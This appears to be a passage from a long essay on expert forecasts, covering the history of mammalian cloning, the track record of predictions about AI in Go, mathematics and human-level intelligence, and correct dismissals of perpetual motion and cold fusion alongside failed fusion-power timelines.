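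Their original observation has held up. More than twenty years later, *Developmental reprogramming after chromosome transfer into mitotic mouse zygotes* (2007) still reported that attempts to put nuclei from body cells into ordinary fertilised eggs had failed. The transfer worked with fertilised eggs that were dividing, when the nuclear membrane has dissolved and the contents of the nucleus have spread through the cell. The earlier attempts probably failed because molecules needed to reset the new nucleus collect in the pronuclei, so McGrath and Solter discarded them whenever they emptied an egg.

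### A negative result that did generalise

That same year, McGrath and Solter used the same technique to make mouse embryos with two sets of genes from mothers and none from a father, or two sets from fathers and none from a mother. They transferred 339 of the first kind and 328 of the second. Five young were born, but their coats showed that each had genes from both a mother and a father, so the experimenters had misidentified a pronucleus. The 348 control embryos, which had one set of genes from each parent, produced 18 young. McGrath and Solter concluded that a mouse needs genes from both parents.

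That conclusion also rested on failures in one species, but it had much broader support. Two other teams reached it in 1984 using different operations on the egg, and geneticists reached it by breeding mice that inherited both copies of a particular chromosome from one parent. When a Japanese team finally raised a mouse with two mothers, in 2004, they had to delete a stretch of DNA first. McGrath and Solter based the cloning claim on one species, one kind of egg and one way of emptying it. Their controls could show that the operation did not kill embryos, but not whether a different operation would succeed.

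### Willadsen's lambs

In 1984, the year of the *Science* paper, Steen Willadsen, a Danish veterinarian working in Cambridge, tried a different species and a different kind of egg. He fused cells from eight-cell sheep embryos with halves of unfertilised sheep eggs and produced live lambs. He published the work in March 1986.

McGrath and Solter replied that the lambs might not prove much about resetting a nucleus. Willadsen himself had shown in 1981 that a single cell from an eight-cell sheep embryo sometimes grows into a lamb without an added egg. This was a fair point about mechanism, but it did not justify a statement about all mammals.

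Sheep are probably easier to clone than mice because their embryos switch on their own genes later. A new embryo relies at first on proteins and genetic messages that the mother stored in the egg. A transferred nucleus has to exchange its old regulatory proteins for the egg's before the embryo's own genes switch on. This happens at the late two-cell stage in mice, at four to eight cells in humans and at eight to sixteen in sheep, so a sheep nucleus gets at least one or two more cell divisions to adjust. The mouse, the standard animal for such experiments, was one of the hardest mammals to clone. Even so, in 1987 Yukio Tsunoda's team in Japan got live mice from eight-cell nuclei by using emptied two-cell embryos as hosts, and Rossant cites a 1993 experiment that did it with unfertilised eggs.

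Whether Willadsen refuted the 1984 prediction depends on what "cloning" means. He copied embryos, which farmers could already do on a small scale by splitting them. If cloning means copying an animal that already exists, the prediction stood for another decade.

### Matching the cell cycles

In 1987 Ian Wilmut, who worked on livestock in Edinburgh, heard in a Dublin bar that Willadsen had produced calves from blastocyst nuclei. Philippidis reports that the news led Wilmut to change the direction of his research. Wilmut used the money he raised to hire Keith Campbell, a specialist in how cells grow and divide.

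A cell copies its DNA once before it divides. An unfertilised egg is paused partway through a division and has high levels of a protein complex that breaks down the membrane of an incoming nucleus and packs its chromosomes tightly. When the experimenter starts development with an electric pulse, the nucleus copies its DNA. A donor nucleus that has not yet copied its DNA goes from two sets of chromosomes to the normal four. One that has already done so goes from four to eight, and one caught in the middle of copying is likely to end up with damaged chromosomes. Campbell and Alberio call this coordination between nucleus and egg "essential". Experimenters who picked donor cells without regard to their stage were therefore ruining many embryos, whether or not the donor nuclei were totipotent.

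Campbell solved this by starving the donor cells for several days, so that they all stopped dividing at the same point, before copying their DNA. In 1995 the Edinburgh team produced two lambs, Megan and Morag, using cells grown in culture from sheep embryos. Solter commented on them in *Nature* in March 1996. He expected cloning from adult cells to be considerably harder, but wrote that nobody could consider it impossible any longer.

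### Dolly

Dolly was born four months later, on 5 July 1996, from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe. The team fused 277 such cells with emptied eggs, kept them in sheep for their first days, and recovered 247. Of these, 29 had developed far enough to transfer to surrogate mothers, and one became a lamb. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, concluded that specialisation had not irreversibly altered any genetic material needed to produce a lamb. The method worked even though nobody then knew in any detail how an egg resets a nucleus. Missing biological detail is also an objection to brain emulation.

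If the true success rate was one in 277, a short run of failures would have meant little. A team that tried 100 eggs would have had a 70 per cent chance of getting no lamb, and would have needed about 830 eggs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. McGrath and Solter's failures in 1984 came from the procedure rather than this kind of bad luck, because they counted blastocysts, and about 12 per cent of Dolly's batch got at least close to that stage.

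A single lamb was also weak evidence that a specialised adult cell could be cloned, and specialists treated it that way. Robert Moor of the Babraham Institute told Travis that with "only one young out of hundreds of tries" it was hard to know whether starvation had made the difference. Rossant thought Dolly might have come from an unspecialised cell in the udder. The ewe had also been pregnant, so the donor cell could conceivably have come from her fetus. By early 1998 nobody had repeated the experiment, and Time's *Was Dolly a Mistake?* reported that Wilmut put the odds of an error at a million to one. DNA tests published that July matched Dolly to stored tissue from the ewe.

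Experts had not agreed about what to expect. Many geneticists admitted they were astonished, but Matthew Scott, president-elect of the Society for Developmental Biology, said that after Gurdon's frogs, Dolly should have been only a "mild surprise".

### Mice again, then monkeys

As of April 1997, every attempt to clone mice from adult cells had failed. Richard Schultz of the University of Pennsylvania suggested to Travis that human embryos might also switch on their genes too early for cloning from adults to work. By that argument, mice should have been harder to clone than humans, because their embryos switch on their genes even earlier. The first mouse cloned from an adult cell was born that October. *Full-term development of mice from enucleated oocytes injected with cumulus cell nuclei* (Wakayama, 1998) describes injecting nuclei from the cells that surround an egg in the ovary directly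 into emptied, unfertilised eggs. Between 2 and 2.8 per cent developed to term. This refuted McGrath and Solter's 1984 conclusion even in mice, the species on which they had based it.

Cloning primates took another twenty years. Researchers in Oregon had cloned monkeys from early embryonic cells by 1997, but attempts with adult and fetal cells kept failing. In 2003 Gerald Schatten's group in Pittsburgh found that removing the chromosomes from a monkey's egg also removes proteins the egg needs for dividing, and judged that cloning a primate might be unachievable with the methods then in use. They were right to limit the claim to those methods, because the team that succeeded used new ones. In January 2018 a group in Shanghai announced two long-tailed macaques cloned from fetal cells, after treating the eggs to remove some of the chemical marks that keep a specialised cell's genes switched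 off. Two more, cloned from adult cells, died soon after birth. In 2024 researchers in China reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. It was the only live birth from 113 cloned embryos, and the researchers had replaced the cells that form the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo.

Human eggs can also reset an adult nucleus. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon made embryonic stem cells by transferring the nuclei of human skin cells into human eggs. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, and almost no scientist thinks it would be safe or right to try.

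## Machine intelligence: Go, mathematics and human-level AI

Predictions about thinking machines were at first too optimistic. In a 1957 talk, the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

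### The early optimists

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and dated the peak of the optimism to 1956–1973. The most quoted forecast is Simon's from 1960, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks it is milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This only partly defends the forecast, because comparative advantage determines who does a job when both could do it, and a person who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in something. Simon was still wrong to predict that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980.

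Other founders made similar forecasts. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date.

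The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was covering and called Alan Turing "Ronald". By 1981 Minsky was endorsing his colleague John McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years.

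It is hard to tell how many of their colleagues shared this optimism. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser points out that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The first survey dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent chose twenty years or less, 32 per cent twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent more than fifty. Only about a quarter were as optimistic as Simon, though some enthusiasts had probably lowered their expectations by then. Because the bold forecasts failed, people still quote them much more often than the survey's cautious answers.

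The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism of the time in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser considers it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant a computer running the programs of the day, which followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Many of those statements have proved false if read literally, but they were accurate about programs of that kind. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful to separate the limits of those programs from the limits of computers in general. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job and groups of components perform a function together. Neural networks now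 do both tasks, and his description fits them fairly well.

### A hundred years for Go

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, sceptics replied that the real test was the board game Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that year that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or longer. He added that a reasonably intelligent person who took up Go could beat every existing program within months. In a 2016 article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the reporter who had interviewed him called his view the prevailing wisdom of the time.

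Hut was right about the programs of 1997. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from August 1998 in which a human player gave one of the best programs an enormous head start of 29 stones and still won.

Forecasters expected a delay because they imagined a Go program that worked like Deep Blue. Such a program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent can't prevent. Scoring is fairly easy in chess, because the side with more pieces is usually winning. It is harder in Go, because all the stones are alike and the value of a group may depend on fighting dozens of moves away.

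Bob Myers, who ran a website on computer Go, gave the Taipei Times (2006) a rough calculation. He estimated that scoring a position takes at least 100 times as long in Go as in chess, and that a player has four times as many options at each move. He concluded that a chess-like approach would need 10²⁷ times as much computing as chess. (The newspaper omitted the superscript and printed 1,027.) Computing power was doubling every eighteen months, so an increase of that size, about 90 doublings, would take about 135 years. That would be the early 2130s, counting from Deep Blue's victory.

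Most of that factor depends on how far ahead the program has to look, because the extra options multiply at every move. The factor reaches 10²⁷ only if the program looks about 41 moves ahead. Deep Blue typically looked about twelve moves ahead, counting both players' moves. At that depth, the same method gives a factor of 1.7 billion, or about 31 doublings, and a date of about 2043. Go may well require a deeper search than that, but nobody knew how much deeper, and the difference between these two depths changed the forecast by ninety years.

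Nobody had to build the computer that Myers described. Strong human players can't examine anything like that many positions, so their skill showed that a method that needed far less computation was possible. Programmers found one in stages. By 2006 a Microsoft team was training a program on a database of professional games. Other programmers stopped trying to score unfinished positions. Their programs played many fast, partly random games from each candidate move through to the end, when the score is easy to count, and spent more time on the moves that won more often. By 2007, according to Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, a new algorithm could take on strong human players.

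Google DeepMind then built AlphaGo around two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical connections. One network learned from human games to suggest a few promising moves, which greatly reduced the number of branches to search. The other estimated from the position alone who was likely to win, a score that earlier programmers couldn't write rules to calculate. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. *Computer Go* lists these matches and reports that in October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing itself.

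Hut had said only that it "may" take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, and he was not a specialist in programming. It took nineteen. Specialists also overestimated the time needed, even shortly before the win. The economist David Friedman recalled in Cato Unbound in 2018 that the field had expected a win over a human champion to take at least another five to ten years.

### Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems

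Forecasters were equally surprised in mathematics, where some had given exact probabilities. In 2022, 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Among other things, they predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three standard tests.

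| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four outcomes all resulted from the same rapid progress in language models, so it is fairer to count one large misjudgement than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the specialists'.

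The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate.

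AI researchers expected research mathematics to take much longer. In a 2023 survey, reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. When more than a thousand researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median date was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was more hopeful, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

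AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The apparent solution came less than two years after December 2024, when the median researcher expected a result of this kind to take about thirty years. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

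Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, was more optimistic than most, but he had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. That was a reasonable worry in 2025, but he greatly underestimated how far the same methods would go. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the advance. The psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

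Experts made similar errors in forecasting how AI would perform on software tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that figure soon after the survey closed, though the questions in the set change over time.

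One group did better, though they were forecasting only one year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting thirty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey of mostly junior AI professionals were largely correct on five tests related to AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same people underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated public interest.

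### "Centuries away"

Sceptics about human-level AI rarely said what would prove them wrong. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in his January 2012 Scientific American column, *In the Year 9595*, that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". He gave two main reasons. First, biologists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system but, as the neuroscientist Christof Koch had remarked, no idea how the worm "thinks". Second, nobody knew how a brain produces conscious thoughts, so nobody could program a machine to have them. Shermer also distrusted prophets who expect the greatest event in history to happen in their own lifetimes.

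His first reason holds only if engineers have to understand a brain before they can match what it does. AlphaGo's designers didn't know how Lee Sedol chose his moves, and didn't need to. The roundworm example is a serious objection to copying a particular brain, but a much weaker one to building a machine that gets the same results in a different way.

Friedman quotes the law professor Ryan Calo as saying that AI was "between a century and infinity away" from approximating "all aspects of human cognition", with a footnote claiming "overwhelming scientific consensus". There was no such consensus. In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. Friedman replied that human-level AI needs a computer about as powerful as a brain and a program to run on it. He thought the computer would probably arrive within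 decades, but the program could come next week, next century or never.

Some people who knew the field well expected a very long wait. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted "well over 100 years", but he had first rewritten the question to require machines both as intelligent and as conscious as humans. The economist Robin Hanson said two to four centuries, or within about a century if brain emulation succeeded. Marcus said 20 to 50 years for machines that could read and reason about new situations as fluently as people, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029.

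### Which definitions machines have met

Whether such predictions have failed depends on the definition of human-level AI. By December 2026 machines had met some definitions and not others.

| What would count | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beating the best human Go players | Met in 2016–17 |
| Reaching gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| Solving a Millennium Prize problem | Apparently met in September 2026, but not yet formally validated |
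| Doing most text-based office tasks acceptably | Met for many tasks, but not reliably |
| Outperforming top professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost | Not met |
| Replacing the best human AI researchers entirely | Not met |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Not met |
| Being conscious, or matching every aspect of human thought | No agreed test |

For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, the paper projects success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030. Success meant work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is some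 way below outperforming a good professional.

Machines have taken over more skilled work in AI research than in any other field. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code going into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites both figures as evidence that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says automation might speed up research less than the raw numbers suggest, because researchers also have to deal with ambiguous goals and wait a long time to find out whether an idea worked.

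Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. The evaluation group METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect AI that could replace the world's best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even the most optimistic of them had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

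A broader panel was far more cautious in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen is included, the probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

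Shermer's and Calo's predictions have therefore not strictly failed. Calo's is very hard to refute, because it holds as long as machines lack even one "aspect" of cognition. But fourteen years into a wait of centuries, no one would expect machines to be already solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. If the panel is even roughly right, Shermer's estimate is several times too long.

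### How the survey medians moved

Since 2012, surveys have asked AI researchers for the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of existing. The samples and questions have varied.

| Date of survey | Who answered | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
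| 2016 | 352 researchers | every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | every or almost every current human task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | as in 2016 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the first of these in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had chosen to work on the subject. That may be why the dates were earlier than in 2016, though the definition was also easier to meet.

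AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, mostly with the same questions, and sent them to people who had published at leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21 per cent of those contacted in 2016 replied. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as "unaided machines" doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

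The project also asked some researchers about occupations instead of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 the tasks version gave an even chance by 2047 and the occupations version gave an even chance by 2116. The gap was 69 years, down from 104 in 2022. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to take over every occupation. The results also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

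The median date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaGo's best-known victories and the first large language models. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. Some of that change could come from the sample, because AI Impacts recruited from six conferences and journals in 2023 and only two in 2022. Chance can also produce large shifts in small groups. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared a small panel's answers from 2016 and 2019 and found that the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. But the 2023 survey was much larger, and researchers also gave earlier dates for many separate milestones, so most of the shift was probably real.

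ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which was a good reason to revise forecasts. But the median date in 2022 was 2060, 38 years away, and a little over a year of news cut that wait by more than a third. A detailed estimate of the remaining work would be unlikely to change so much in a year, so many researchers had probably chosen a distant date without much analysis. They were experts on building AI systems, which did not give them a method for dating events decades ahead.

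This doesn't make the 2047 date reliable either, since the same population produced it with the same method. The 2023 respondents also gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, twenty years before their median. That wide range probably reflects their knowledge better than any single year does.

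## Dismissals that were right and promises that failed

Collections of bad predictions leave out experts who correctly dismissed ideas such as perpetual motion. They also rarely include enthusiasts who promised a machine too early. Herbert Simon predicted artificial intelligence within twenty years, and the neuroscientist who founded the Human Brain Project expected a simulated brain within ten.

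### Perpetual motion

In 1775 La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, sent the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris a paper on squaring the circle. He calculated π as 256/81, using a rule that the square root of a number is one eighth of it, which is true of 64 but not of numbers in general. The Academy had severely criticised an earlier paper of his in 1772. This time, on 3 May, its members voted to accept no more papers on the subject. According to Jacob's *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (2005), the Academy had received more than three hundred since 1686.

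The minutes for the day of the vote mention only squaring the circle, although popular histories describe the vote as a ban on perpetual motion machines. Jacob writes that the ban also covered perpetual motion and dividing an angle into three equal parts, and the mathematician Ernest William Hobson adds doubling the cube. Both are probably describing the longer statement that the Academy published in its volume for 1775, which Hobson attributes to Condorcet, the Academy's secretary.

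The Academy's reasons were mostly practical. Its members had learned over seventy years that criticism never changed a circle-squarer's mind. Some families had also suffered because of a rumour that governments had promised a large reward for a solution. The only mathematical reason was that James Gregory and Newton had shown a related problem to be insoluble. A writer in the Academy's memoirs for 1701 had remarked that geometers would long ago have called the problem impossible if they had not needed a proof. Nobody had a proof until Ferdinand Lindemann found one in 1882, more than a century after the vote.

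The vote was therefore a decision about how to spend time. This is easier to justify than a prediction that something is impossible, because it required only that the next paper was very unlikely to be right. Three hundred failures are good evidence of that, because every attempt was limited to the same tools, a ruler and compass.

The journalist Simon Linguet complained that the Academy was acting like a church synod that had decided to stop answering its clergy's questions. He had a point, since an institution that stops reading proposals can't discover that it was wrong about one. But the astronomer Jean Sylvain Bailly had already pointed out in 1769 that if circle-squarers could keep appealing to new referees, every member would have to serve as one before the circle-squarers were convinced.

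For perpetual motion, the Academy had a better argument. A falling weight can do work, but lifting it back to its starting height takes at least as much, so a wheel driven by weights gains nothing in a full turn and loses a little to friction. In an 1862 lecture, Helmholtz said that eighteenth-century mechanics could prove this for the mechanical forces then known. It could not rule out a machine that also used heat, chemical reactions, electricity or magnetism. The Academy's refusal covered those machines too, so it went further than anyone could then prove.

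Helmholtz had closed most of the gap in 1847, two years before his experiments on the frog's nerve. In *On the Conservation of Force*, he began by assuming that no combination of natural bodies can produce force continually from nothing. By "force" he meant what physicists now call energy. He imagined a group of bodies that do work as they move from one arrangement to another, and then someone pushing them back. If the bodies did more work along one route than it took to return them by another, an engineer could repeat the cycle and gain the difference each time. The assumption rules this out, so the work must be the same by every route. A weight *m* raised to a height *h* therefore stores a fixed amount of work, *mgh* (*g* is the strength of gravity), and if it falls freely it arrives with that amount as energy of motion, ½*mv*². Helmholtz then applied the same reasoning to heat, electricity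 and magnetism.

Experiments can test the law that forbids perpetual motion, even though the law looks circular because it starts from the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible. The assumption implies, for example, that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat, whatever the method. James Joule tested this in the 1840s by stirring water with paddles, forcing it through narrow tubes, compressing air and running electric currents, and got roughly the same amount of heat per unit of work each time. Thousands of later measurements, most made by people with no interest in perpetual motion, have agreed with the law.

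The second law of thermodynamics rules out some perpetual motion machines that conservation of energy would allow. For example, a ship that drew heat from the sea and turned all of it into motion would create no energy, yet it would never need fuel. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, stated the law as an impossibility in 1851, and his statement has stood for 175 years. He also expressed a lack of faith in aeroplanes, less than ten years before the Wrights flew.

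Some devices that look like perpetual motion machines do work, because they have a hidden supply of energy. In the 1760s James Cox and John Joseph Merlin built a clock that needed no winding. It ran on changes in air pressure, which moved the mercury in a large barometer, though Cox advertised it as true perpetual motion. A sealed box of radium, which stays warm for centuries, would have looked even more suspicious to the Academy. Physicists who trusted the conservation of energy looked for a store of energy inside the radium and found one in the nucleus. The conservation law is therefore a safer guide than a policy of refusing to examine such devices, though examining them has usually been a waste of time. In the 1980s, for example, a US court had government scientists test Joseph Newman's motor, and they found that it put out no more power than its batteries supplied.

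### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop apparatus. They passed an electric current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Cramer (1989) already put the word "discovery" in quotation marks in *Cold Fusion*, a magazine column written early that May.

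Physicists had strong reasons for doubt. Nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at temperatures of millions of degrees, when they move fast enough to overcome the repulsion (Science Musings, 2000). In 1989 Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated how often the two nuclei in an ordinary deuterium molecule would fuse without heating. At the rate they found, a Sun's mass of deuterium would produce about three fusions a year. Palladium doesn't obviously help, since it usually holds the nuclei further apart than they are in the molecule.

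The missing radiation was even harder to explain. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. One watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would release more than 800 billion neutrons. Anyone who spent an afternoon beside an apparatus producing that much radiation would probably have received a fatal dose. Fleischmann and Pons reported several watts, yet they stayed healthy, and the neutrons they claimed to detect were too few by a factor of many millions. Supporters had to suppose both that fusion was happening at an enormously increased rate and that it was releasing its energy in a way nobody had ever seen.

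Other laboratories tried the experiment and most found nothing. In *What is the current scientific thinking on cold fusion?*, Saeta and Schaffer wrote eight years later that most scientists no longer considered it a real phenomenon, though a small and vocal minority did. That minority blamed the failures on too little hydrogen in the palladium. Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California, had detected extra heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* reports that this state is hard to keep steady long enough to measure anything reliably. The explanation could be true, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute, because supporters can apply it to any negative result.

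Google later paid about $10 million for a search by a team from several universities and laboratories. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported that the team had started from the possibility that scientists had given up too early, but had found no evidence of the effect. This is better evidence than the hurried replications of 1989, since the team had years to work and would have been delighted by a positive result. They still thought it too soon to rule out cold fusion entirely. Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) noted that no reproducible experiment supports it.

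The team had also hoped to learn something useful about hydrogen in palladium, and Ball thinks their later work fulfilled that hope. In 2025 they reported that loading extra deuterium into a palladium target raised its fusion rate by about 15 per cent. But they were bombarding the target with fast deuterium ions, whose energy overcame the repulsion, and the apparatus used far more power than it released.

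Arthur C. Clarke, who had collected many mistaken dismissals of spaceflight, supported cold fusion for the rest of the century. In 1997 he told the journalist Andrew Robinson that the treatment of cold fusion was "probably the greatest scandal in the history of science" and offered to pay a British institution to investigate. He accepted that many of the claims were delusions or frauds, but thought enough remained to convince any unbiased observer. In October 1999 he was still urging the editors of Scientific American to take the subject more seriously.

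Clarke was not generally credulous, and he rejected spoon-bending and alien abductions. He had probably learned from the history of rockets to distrust expert dismissals. The enthusiasts had the better physics in that case, but the sceptics had it on cold fusion. Dana Rohrabacher, a member of the US House science committee, had used the history in the same way in June 1989. His *Turkey Today, Genius Tomorrow?* began with a saying credited to Clarke, that people first say a great idea won't work, then that it is useless, and finally that they supported it all along. The first reaction doesn't show that an idea is great, because people also say that bad ideas won't work.

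Nuclei can fuse at low temperatures. In 1956 Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley observed this when a muon, a short-lived particle about 200 times as heavy as an electron, replaced an electron and pulled two nuclei close together. Making muons takes more energy than the fusions release. Cold fusion breaks no conservation law, so the case against the Utah claim is less absolute than the case against perpetual motion. The case against the Utah claim rests on well-tested nuclear physics, the absence of the neutrons that fusion should have produced, and more than thirty years without a repeatable experiment.

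### Power from hot fusion

The Sun runs on fusion and the hydrogen bomb had used it since 1952, so nobody doubted that it works at high temperatures. Nearly all the optimists about controlled fusion were specialists. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who headed India's atomic energy programme, told a United Nations conference in 1955 that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades" (reprinted by Gateway House). At the next conference, according to Modern Power Systems, a journalist asked him how long it would take now, and he answered twenty years minus two.

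American officials gave similar dates. The Atomic Energy Commission said in the 1950s that commercial fusion was 25 years off, Power Magazine reports. Amasa Bishop, who ran the US programme, was a little more careful, and ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes him as thinking it "reasonable to hope" for a full-scale machine within ten or twenty years. In 1968 the magazine now called Science News ran a forecast under the heading "Power within 30 years", which its article *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints.

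| Forecast made | By whom | Fusion power expected by |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | 1975 |
| 1950s | US Atomic Energy Commission | about 1975–1985 |
| 1950s | Amasa Bishop | the late 1970s at the latest (a hope) |
| mid-1960s | General Electric | not in the foreseeable future |
| 1968 | Science News | 1998 |

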